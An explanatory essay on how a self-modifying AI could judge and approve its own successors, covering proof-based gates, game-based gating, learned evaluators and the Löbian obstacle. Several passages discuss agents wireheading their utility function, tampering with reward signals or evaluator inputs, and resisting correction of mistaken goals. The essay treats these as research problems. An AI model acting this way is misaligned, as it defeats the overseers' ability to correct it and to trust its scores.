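# Trusting a learned predictor to approve an agent's own successors

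## How an agent can decide whether to accept a successor

An AI system that can edit its own code, or train a model to replace itself, needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Programmers face a similar problem when they update software, and they use tests, code review and the option of going back to the old version. But a bad software update doesn't make the programmers less competent, whereas a self-improving agent that accepts a bad update leaves a worse agent in charge of further updates.

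The usual arrangement is a loop in which a *proposer* suggests a candidate and a *gate* accepts or rejects it. The proposer can be the agent itself, a search procedure or another model, and the candidate might be a patch to the agent's code, a reworded prompt or a newly trained model. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes the *successor*, which replaces the current agent and is the starting point for the next round of proposals. Otherwise, the current agent stays and the proposer tries again. Automated AI research pipelines already run such loops.

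Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, define the loop mathematically. They treat the current agent p and the candidate q as programs, and the gate as a procedure V that reads both and always stops with 1 for accept or 0 for reject. A separate function J, the *true score*, measures how well a program would in fact fulfil the goals in question. The candidate is an improvement when J(q) > J(p). J can depend on everything a program would ever do, and Moser and colleagues allow it to be uncomputable, meaning that no procedure could work it out in every case. In practice, J often can't be calculated simply because the consequences that matter have not happened yet when the gate has to decide.

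Accepting a candidate that is worse than the current agent, or unsafe, is a *false approval*. Rejecting a better candidate is a *missed improvement*. Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if everything it accepts is a strict improvement, and complete if it accepts every strict improvement. Their soundness is slightly stricter than avoiding false approvals, because it also rules out accepting a candidate exactly as good as the current agent. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The difficulty is in getting a tolerable amount of both, and what is tolerable depends on the stakes. A false approval may be hard to reverse, whereas the chance lost in a missed improvement may come again.

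### Demanding a proof

The most demanding gate of this kind belongs to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts life with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It works through pairs, each consisting of some code that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that code, until it finds a proof of the following "target theorem":

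*expected utility of running this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the machine as it is*

Utility here typically means the sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's lifetime, taking into account the resources that computation uses. Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace almost any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of that inequality includes the value of continuing to search, because a machine left as it is would keep searching and might find a better rewrite tomorrow. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that switching beats waiting for whatever the search would have found later. From this Schmidhuber derives a theorem that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and utility function. The proof for a rewrite only has to show which side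 of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. One of his examples is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8:30. The agent has no time to optimize its route to the supermarket, but it may well be able to prove that setting off now beats going hungry.

The machine needs axioms that formally describe each step its hardware takes, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond to its outputs, its own initial code, and its utility function. Somebody could write these axioms for a sorting routine. For a system that advises people or runs experiments, nobody has environment axioms that are both true and strong enough to prove much. Better theorem provers do not help, because a proof from false axioms establishes nothing about the world. Logic itself also limits this method, because some rewrites are improvements even though no proof of this exists.

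### Testing the candidate: AlphaGo Zero

A gate can instead test the candidate by running it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without learning from human games, had a gate like this. The best neural network so far played games against itself, and training on those games produced a new version every 1,000 steps. Each new version then played 400 games against the current best. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced the current best as the source of training games and as the opponent for the next candidate.

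The extra five percentage points make it less likely that a network passes by luck. If the new network is exactly as strong as the old one, it wins each game with probability one half, so its share of wins over 400 games has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. To exceed it, the network needs at least 221 wins, which has about a 2% chance of happening. This calculation assumes the games are independent. The real chance could be higher, because both networks always played the move their search ranked first, so some games may have been similar.

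Strictness has its own cost, and a looser gate makes it visible. KataGo, a later Go program, accepted any candidate that won at least 100 games out of 200, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The same arithmetic gives each gate's chance of accepting candidates of different strengths:

| Candidate's true win rate against the current network | Chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's gate | Chance of passing KataGo's gate |
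|---|---|---|
| 48% (slightly worse) | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% (equal) | 2% | 53% |
| 52% (slightly better) | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's acceptance test almost never accepted a weaker network, but it rejected a slightly better one about nine times in ten. KataGo's test accepted most slightly better networks, but also nearly a third of slightly worse ones. Playing more test games would reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but would take more computation.

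DeepMind then dropped the gate. AlphaZero, the successor program that also learned chess and shogi, kept a single network, updated it continually, and always used the latest version for self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match shows that a program could reach that level without a gate, but it does not isolate the gate's effect, because AlphaZero differed in other ways too, such as its treatment of the board's symmetries. A plausible reason the gate was not needed is that self-play corrects a slightly bad update, since the network goes on to lose games and learn from them.

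### When there is no game to play

Go is close to an ideal setting for a gate. The rules determine who won, so the test measures something very close to the goal, though beating the previous network is not the same as beating every opponent. Results also come quickly. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move, so even a game of the maximum length, 722 moves, took less than five minutes. A lost game harms nobody, and the old network is still on disk.

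Suppose a successor's job is to manage a research programme for ten years. There is no rule for declaring a winner, and by the time the result arrives, the old agent may be unable to resume. A test can cover the first week or a simulated version of the job, but somebody then has to guess how the rest would go. Schmidhuber points out that, in the extreme case of an agent with a single life, finding out what a behaviour is worth by trying it can take its entire life, so it can test only one program. His earlier method, the success-story algorithm, accepted self-modifications before evaluating them. At intervals it checked whether reward had been coming in faster since each modification, and it undid those that failed the check. This works where the agent can reverse a change and survive the time spent under a bad one.

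A system can also pass a short test and fail later. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test but would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing of a very capable system is not enough without a formal understanding of why it should behave well in use. Hardly any deployed software meets this standard.

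### Why an agent cannot just simulate a smarter successor

If the outcomes come too late to observe, the agent can't rely on working out in advance what the successor would do in each situation and judging those actions directly, because a successor is worth having for the actions it will find that the current agent would not. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play at least as well by making those moves. A designer who builds a better player than herself therefore can't foresee all its moves unaided. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who emphasized how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

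A reader commenting on the Arbital page correctly objects that a person could execute Deep Blue's program by hand, on paper, and get every move right. The principle therefore holds only under a limit on time or computing power, which real agents have. Hibbard observes in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that an agent already using its limited resources to approximate the value of its options cannot also use them to calculate what it would conclude with more resources, and that the environment keeps changing while it tries. Running the successor itself, as AlphaGo Zero's gate did, avoids this problem for a few hundred games but does not cover every situation the successor will meet.

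The agent can still be confident about results. As a chess program gets stronger, an onlooker can be more sure that it will win but less sure of its next move. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *Vingean reflection* for this kind of reasoning, in which an agent judges a more capable successor without working out its particular actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the similar example of people planning a drive to an unfamiliar city, who choose the route, leave the individual steps open, and trust their later selves to manage. It also points out that the standard theory of rational choice is a poor guide here, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that its successor will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly what it will do.

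### Learning to predict how a successor will turn out

A learned *evaluator* is one way to judge a successor abstractly, without listing the successor's future actions. Its designers train it on earlier candidates whose outcomes they know. It takes information about a new candidate, such as its code or a sample of its behaviour, and returns a score for expected goal fulfilment. The gate accepts the candidate if the score is high enough.

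In an early version by Hibbard, the evaluator is part of the agent. For each past action, the agent calculates the utility that followed up to the present, giving later utility less weight. It adds these figures to its history as further observations, then searches for a program that explains the whole history well, favoring short ones. The agent uses that program to predict the figure for each available action, including actions that would give it more computing power, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Hibbard again uses chess as an illustration. A study by Ferreira found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, so a programmer can estimate the strength of a deeper-searching version before building it.

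Hibbard's agent revises its predictions as its history grows. Other designs use an evaluator that is trained once and then held fixed, so that a successor cannot relax the standard for approving its own successors.

A learned evaluator needs no axioms about the world and can quickly score any candidate. If early signs of success have gone together with later success in the past, it can use the early signs to judge a new candidate. But it needs past cases with known outcomes, and the new candidate must resemble them in the relevant ways. A proof is about the proposed rewrite itself and a test at least runs it, whereas a learned score extends a pattern found in other programs. Ferreira's relation is reasonable evidence about a chess program that searches one move deeper than those he studied, but much weaker evidence about a program that plays on different principles. Choosing candidates for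 their high scores makes the score less reliable still, because it favours candidates the evaluator overrates, which is a form of Goodhart's law.

### Robust delegation

Demski and Garrabrant classify these problems as *robust delegation*. An initial agent wants to build a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. In one sense the initial agent has all the power, because it decides exactly what to build, but in another the successor does, because it is much more intelligent. Their relationship resembles that of an employer and an employee, or in economists' terms a principal and an agent, except that the employer designs the employee from scratch and then cannot follow what the employee is doing.

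On this view, it makes little difference whether the successor is a new machine or the same machine after an update. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Robust Delegation*, a web version of the same material, treats an agent's future self as another part of the environment, one the agent can influence but has no special reason to trust. People who build an AI system to pursue their aims are in the same position as the initial agent.

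Vingean reflection is one of the open problems that Demski and Garrabrant list under this heading. Another is corrigibility, getting a successor to accept correction even when its goals give it a reason to resist. A third is value learning, in which the successor has to work out the goals of a predecessor that is less intelligent and has inconsistent goals. A learned evaluator is a statistical approach to Vingean reflection. It still faces the value learning problem, because every training example needs a label for how well that candidate turned out, and somebody has to decide whose goals to judge it by.

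## What the evaluator has to predict: whose goals, and how far ahead

Labelling a past successor a success requires choosing whose goals to judge it by and when to judge it. A self-modification can change an agent's goals as well as its abilities, so the old agent and the new one may rate the same outcome differently. The timing matters too, because a successor that does well this month may be a poor starting point for next month's proposals. "Expected goal fulfilment" specifies neither the goals nor the timing, and an evaluator trained on the wrong choice could predict its target perfectly and still approve bad successors.

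### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that can rewrite itself at every step. One part of each action affects the world, like a chess move, and the other selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. A utility function u gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The agent adds these values up, multiplying the value n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

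At step t, such an agent could value an action in any of three ways. In the formulas, hₖ is the history of the world up to step k, and each sum runs over all k from t onwards.

| Value function | Formula | Utility function that judges step k | Policy that chooses later actions in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_old[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)] | the one the agent has adopted by then | the present one |
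| Ignorant | E_old[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | the present one | the present one |
| Realistic | E_new[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | the present one | whichever one the agent has by then |

E_old is an average over futures in which the present policy stays in effect even if the agent modifies itself. E_new is an average over futures in which each new policy takes over as soon as the agent adopts it.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether somebody has just won. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

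Under the hedonistic formula, every step after this command scores 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and playing good chess cannot beat that. Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving without anyone restoring the old function.

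The ignorant formula gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, because its forecast has the agent following its current policy even after a modification. An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent to self-modification, and might type the command or wreck its own circuits.

A realistic agent predicts that a player who gets the maximum score for any move will lose games, and it judges those losses by its current utility function, so it does not use the command. The general theorem is that if the first policy maximizes the realistic value, then at every later step the policy in force picks an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have picked. The proof is by induction. Choosing a successor that would act worse has a lower value, so an optimal policy would not do it. This result covers every optimal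 policy, whereas Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged.

The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends directly on the modifications. It also covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for circumstances that never arise. The theorem is more informative about safety than about improvement. In this model, thinking takes no time or resources and the first policy is already optimal, so no successor could be better. Real agents look for successors because their thinking is limited and their policies can be improved.

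Depending on its training labels, a learned evaluator can learn any of the three value functions. If the labels come from a success metric that successors can edit, it learns the hedonistic value. If engineers run a candidate successor briefly and then let the current agent finish the job, it learns something close to the ignorant value. To train it on the realistic value, engineers have to run the successor with its changed goals and score the results by the standard that applied before the change.

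### Maximizing a signal or judging an outcome

In the chess example, realistic valuation does not prevent the agent from tampering with the chessboard program until it reports wins. The agent's utility function just returns the reward it receives, so tampering would score very well, and Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out. The problem is treating a reward signal as the goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this is not what people want from them. He proposes instead an agent that applies a utility function to the outcomes it expects.

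The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains the difference with an agent containing a box that issues rewards and is good at working out what people would reward. An agent that maximizes the box's future output has a motive to seize the box and turn the output up. If the agent instead describes each plan's expected outcome to the box as it is today and picks the plan with the highest score, seizing the box scores badly, because the box is still intact when it rates that outcome and people would not have rewarded it.

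A gate can predict what the world will be like under a successor and have a frozen evaluator score that prediction, or it can predict what score the same evaluator will display once the successor is running. Freezing the evaluator's weights makes only the first method safe from tampering, because a successor that cannot change the weights may still control the evaluator's inputs.

### An agent that is only nearly optimal

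The safety theorem requires an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this requirement, along with three other idealizations, and keep the rest of the model. They ask how much future value, measured from step t onwards, the agent can have lost by step t.

| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose |
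|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best available total by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Its probabilities for what it will observe are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| It discounts the future too steeply | an amount that depends only on its discount factor and the correct one |

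Only the top row contains t, and the possible loss there grows exponentially with t because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when evaluated from step 1, so an agent with a tolerance of ε can adopt a plan that loses ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. Take γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum total of 10. The permitted loss passes 1 at step 23 and reaches the maximum total by step 45. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, it reaches the maximum total at step 460.

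Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does nearly this badly. Each version acts perfectly and hands over to the next in a fixed series, until one version takes the worst action and all its successors do the same from then on. With the figures above, the agent behaves perfectly for 44 steps and is useless from the 45th, yet judged from the start, the whole plan is less than 0.1 worse than the best one. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of the best in every situation could not do this.

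The other three kinds of agent optimize perfectly, but for a slightly wrong target. They calculate that any successor with a different target would be worse, so the error stays the same size, and they lose no more with self-modification than without it.

These are worst cases, because in the model the agent can make any modification at any time and nobody can step in to correct it. Tětek and colleagues do not expect every slightly imperfect agent to deteriorate like this. Someone who cared only about the discounted total would have no reason to object, but designers usually discount because long-range planning is hard to compute, and they still care what happens at step 45. An evaluator that predicts a discounted total to within 1% can also miss such late outcomes on its first approval, before errors accumulate over successive approvals.

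### When the present goals are wrong

Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent protects whatever goals it starts with, including mistaken ones. If designers misspecify the first utility function and later try to fix it, the agent will resist because the fix makes the future worse by its current goals. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will prefer a successor that has stopped learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper Everitt co-wrote, describes an agent that protects its initial reward function by staying away from the user and keeps gathering rocks.

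The loss from an error in the utility function depends on the error's size. Tětek and colleagues show that if the function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2% of the attainable total, however many successors inherit the function. At an error of 0.5 per step, their bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the loss.

The other two value functions do not solve this problem. A hedonistic agent would accept a correction, but it would accept a utility function that always returns 1 even more readily. An ignorant agent has no motive to resist a correction, which is desirable, but it also has no motive to avoid damaging itself.

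*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent does not have to protect its goals. An agent that abandons a goal is not irrational for doing so, according to the paper, because after the change the old goal is no longer its own and it has no obligation to pursue it. This may well be right about rationality, but it makes little difference to a gate built on the realistic formula, which scores the change beforehand, while the agent still has the old goal.

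A more useful reply is that the agent's present goals can include uncertainty about what people want. Suppose the agent gives a 60% probability to people wanting rocks and 40% to their wanting diamonds. A successor that gathers rocks forever has an expected score of 0.6. One that spends a tenth of its time finding out what people want, and the rest gathering it, has an expected score of 0.9, so the agent would prefer it by its present standard. This only helps with mistakes the agent considers possible. If it gives diamonds a probability of zero, it will expect to gain nothing from finding out.

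Doubt about which goals to pursue can also give an agent a reason to influence the answer. MIRI's example is a drug that makes people care only about taking it, which would make their preferences very easy to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies this kind of manipulation and reports a full solution for agents that hold probability distributions over utility functions. He adds that nobody yet knew how to build general agents with the features the solution requires.

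*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the problem by modifying the agent's goal. It proves that every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value on its own survival, has a modified version under which the agent accepts updates. The agent also loses no performance, provided that switching to the modified version changes only the chance that the goal survives and nothing else about how the environment behaves. This condition is strong, because people will probably treat a system differently if they know it accepts corrections.

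There is a little experimental evidence on letting agents revise their own values. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), self-improving agents worked on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, with different stated values such as openness or conservation. The range of the six groups' average final scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when agents could rewrite them. With revision allowed, openness still scored highest and conservation lowest, but openness no longer significantly outscored the control group. Revision reduced the effect of the starting values, whether good or bad. With ten runs per variant, this is suggestive at most, and the researchers could see it only because they kept scoring every agent on a fixed benchmark.

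Designers of a learned evaluator therefore have equally good reason to prevent successors from changing its standard and to keep the ability to change it themselves.

### Counting a successor's descendants

Even when the goal is correct, someone still has to choose how far ahead the evaluator should look. Discounting acts as a soft horizon. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 44 makes up less than 1% of the total weight. If an agent will go on being modified, many of the consequences beyond that point come through its descendants. A mediocre successor that is good at improving itself may therefore be worth more than a strong one whose every modification fails.

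Coding agents make this measurable. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that holds its prompts, tools and control logic. The agent can edit its scaffold, while the model stays fixed. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) describes a search that keeps all versions in a family tree and repeatedly decides which to modify next. This decision has lower stakes than approving a successor, since the search can return to any older version, but it requires the same forecast. Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), based the decision on each agent's own benchmark score.

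Wang and colleagues instead define the productivity of a lineage, which they call clade metaproductivity after the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

*CMP(a) = E[highest U among agent a and all its descendants when the search ends]*

U is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent solves. CMP uses the same U for every generation and takes into account how later versions will actually behave, so it is a realistic value in Everitt's sense. CMP also depends on the remaining budget. When no further modifications are possible, CMP(a) equals U(a), and the more rounds remain, the more the agent's ability to improve matters. Because the search rule determines which descendants are created, an agent's value depends partly on how well later decisions are made. An evaluator that makes those decisions therefore has to predict its own future choices as well.

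The paper proves that knowing the true CMP is enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. At each step, the machine chooses between a parent agent and its child, and CMP is exactly the expected final result of continuing from each. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of budget and that proofs use none. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, especially the restriction to a single life in which the machine cannot try anything twice.

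The true CMP is unknown, so the search estimates it by pooling test results across the lineage. If an agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its two children pass 6 out of 10 and 14 out of 20, its estimate is 24/40, or 60%, compared with 40% from its own tests alone. The search then picks agents partly at random, with better chances for those with higher estimates. Wang and colleagues tested each system's guide by comparing its predictions for agents in the finished trees with the best score that any descendant of each agent had reached. The first two rows of the table give results that weight each prediction by the number of test results behind it, with unweighted figures in brackets.

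| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 0.444 (0.444) | 0.285 (0.406) | 0.778 (0.512) |
| Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot | 0.274 (0.274) | 0.383 (0.357) | 0.626 (0.873) |
| Final agent, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks; start 40%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final agent, Polyglot (start 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
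| CPU-hours, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| CPU-hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

An agent's own score accounted for only 8% to 20% of the variation in how well its best descendant did (the square of the weighted correlation). These figures may be too high, because both older systems modify high scorers more often, which gives those agents more descendants and so more chances at a high maximum. The same bias probably inflates the pooled estimate's correlation too, and on SWE-bench its lead in the unweighted correlation is small.

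Unlike an agent's own score, the pooled estimate also includes how its other descendants did. To make the test fair, the researchers left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, so they were in effect predicting one branch of a family from the others. That is a sensible check, but it doesn't help with a new agent, which has no descendants, so its pooled record is just its own.

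The gains in the final agents are less clear than the correlations. On 60 tasks, the difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is two tasks. The saving in computing time is large, but part of it comes from running modifications and tests in parallel. In a bigger and more convincing run, with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the search raised the score of an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from another collection that the search had never used. On the same model, its original ancestor solved 34.8% and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6%.

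*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the lineage-based selection but changes how modifications are generated. The system may show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage, instead of a single failed attempt. By editing only the scaffold, it raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

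### Measuring the ability to improve

Researchers can also test an agent's ability to produce successors more directly. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents that holds the improving agent fixed, has it generate several children, picks the best on one set of tasks and reports that child's score on another. To compare an old improver with a new one, researchers should start both with the same information and report the result as a function of the computation used. Otherwise, an improver that merely searched longer can be mistaken for one that searches better.

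The answer may not hold under other conditions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other programs. The rewritten version was better with GPT-4 as the underlying model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An evaluator given only the code would have to score both cases the same.

Some changes improve an agent's performance now by reducing its ability to learn later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes this as a tension between utility and learning. If an agent keeps enlarging the range of patterns it can represent, too many of those patterns fit a limited amount of feedback, so corrections on a few cases no longer carry over to new ones. A test run just after the modification would show the performance gain but not the damage to learning, which appears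 only when someone tries to teach the agent something.

Training an evaluator to foresee any of this requires labels that cover whole lineages, which can only be obtained by letting lineages grow. For coding agents in a sandbox, this takes some computing time, and all the experiments in the Huxley-Gödel paper together cost about $5,000. But a successor that acts in the world has to be approved before its lineage can grow.

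## What could justify trusting the evaluator's verdict

Anyone who lets an evaluator approve a successor that has not yet acted needs a reason to believe the score. A proof would be the strongest reason, but proofs cover only some of what matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that good ordinary estimates are enough. Decision theorists have worked out when it makes sense to hand a decision to an adviser with different beliefs or goals.

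### What proofs can cover

AI may make it much easier to prove that programs are correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that language models suit this work because it does not matter if they make things up. A proof checker, itself a small, verified program, rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. If verification becomes easy enough, engineers can verify much more software, and Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its own code correct than have people review it.

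Such proofs suit properties that engineers can define exactly, for example that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That property depends only on the program and its inputs, whereas how well a successor fulfils its goals also depends on the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an agent based on proof must assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in. Because those priors are arbitrary, the agent's proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. A gate could still require proofs of some narrow properties, such as that a successor's code cannot overwrite the evaluator's files, and use a learned score for the rest.

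### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on them, even if its axioms about the world are correct. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show this with an agent that has a default action and an untrusted "suggester", which acts as the proposer. The suggester may offer another action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes that action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. If the default is to do nothing and everything the agent's axioms prove is true, even a terrible suggester cannot make the agent do worse than nothing.

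Now suppose the suggester proposes building a successor that works the same way. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's default action is at least as good as the agent's own default.
2. According to its code, the successor will either take its default or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. So the successor will do at least as well as the agent's own default.

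The agent may be able to prove the first two steps from its knowledge of the environment and the successor's code. The third is the problem. The successor has not found its proofs yet, so the agent cannot check them one by one and needs a general principle instead. If □φ means "the agent's theory T proves φ", and the successor uses the same theory, the principle is

*□φ → φ, for every statement φ*

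If a theory T is consistent and strong enough for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply, it cannot prove every instance of the principle "if T proves φ, then φ". When φ is "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to T being consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for some statement φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ", and it also proves that it proves L, so it proves φ. φ then follows from □φ → φ. T can carry out this argument, so it proves "if T proves L, then φ". That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore proves φ.

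The argument does not require φ to be true. φ could state that some disastrous action is at least as good as the default, so an agent that adopted the principle could prove this about every action, and its gate would accept anything. An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this but cannot complete step 3, so it rejects successors that are obviously fine. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013.

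### The procrastination paradox

Trusting a successor too much can also cause a failure that doesn't depend on formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next step will be either to press the button or to wait because it has found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons like this at every step and never presses the button.

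An agent that accepts □φ → φ can turn this reasoning into a formal proof. An agent that uses only ZFC and presses the button by default cannot prove that waiting is as good, so it presses. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and a way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The reasoning fails because, without a deadline, each agent's confidence rests only on the next one's. If the button had to be pressed by step 10, the agent at step 10 could not pass the job on, and the earlier agents would be right to rely on it. A system by Christiano and others that uses probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same problem. A learned evaluator could have it too, if it scored successors by what their descendants will eventually achieve. It might approve version after version that is excellent at preparing the next one,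 while none of them does the job. The Huxley-Gödel search avoids this because it counts the best result when a fixed budget runs out.

Logicians have found partial repairs. One is a tower of theories that starts with ZFC, in which each theory adds the principle that the theory below it proves only truths. An agent that starts on the seventh level can approve a successor on the sixth, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom. A better construction has infinitely many theories, and an agent using any one of them can trust the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. This trust covers only statements of the form "at every time, some condition has held so far", where a computer could check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form, but "somebody eventually presses the button" does not. The construction can also handle discounted reward, because rewards after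 a given step can add only a known, shrinking amount to the total. Discounting also reduces the reward for pressing the button later.

Another repair is to limit the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic instead. Its agents need strong evidence for their beliefs and do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived for them, which removes the contradiction, but such an agent still needs evidence that a particular successor is good.

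A learned evaluator avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem because it produces scores and never infers that a statement is true from the existence of a proof. Its scores need some justification other than a proof.

### Christiano's argument for ordinary estimates

Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from Christiano's blog, argues that a competent reasoner needs no special theory of self-trust:

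1. Suppose an agent shares our values and can estimate any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we can.
2. How good the world will be if a certain successor exists is just another such quantity.
3. A good estimator does not predictably guess too high or too low, so the agent will not predictably misjudge the successor.
4. The agent will therefore give the successor's existence the right weight in its decisions, and needs no special licence to build it.

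On this view, techniques for approving successors are useful only if they improve the agent's predictions. Christiano adds that people have no axiom of self-trust either. They trust themselves as far as experience supports it. They can treat their past judgement like a wise colleague's opinion, which counts as evidence but may be outweighed by other evidence.

He thinks this also makes self-referential puzzles less troubling. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Someone who learns that they assign X a probability of 49% should then come to believe X. That works if X refers to the earlier probability, but if X refers to the current one, believing it makes it false, so part of the puzzle remains.

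The first premise assumes most of what an engineer would have to establish. Christiano's agent has human-level judgement about everything, whereas a learned evaluator has a track record only on the kinds of successor in its training data. This difference also matters for his reply to the worry that a first AI with a gap in its standards of reasoning would build successors with the same gap. He argues that an effective reasoner adopts whatever patterns of reasoning lead to accurate predictions. An evaluator with frozen weights can't do that, however many of its predictions fail.

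The second premise is true, but a successor's value is unusually hard to learn about. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but data on how a successor did may take years to arrive, and the evaluator never gets data on how the rejected candidates would have done.

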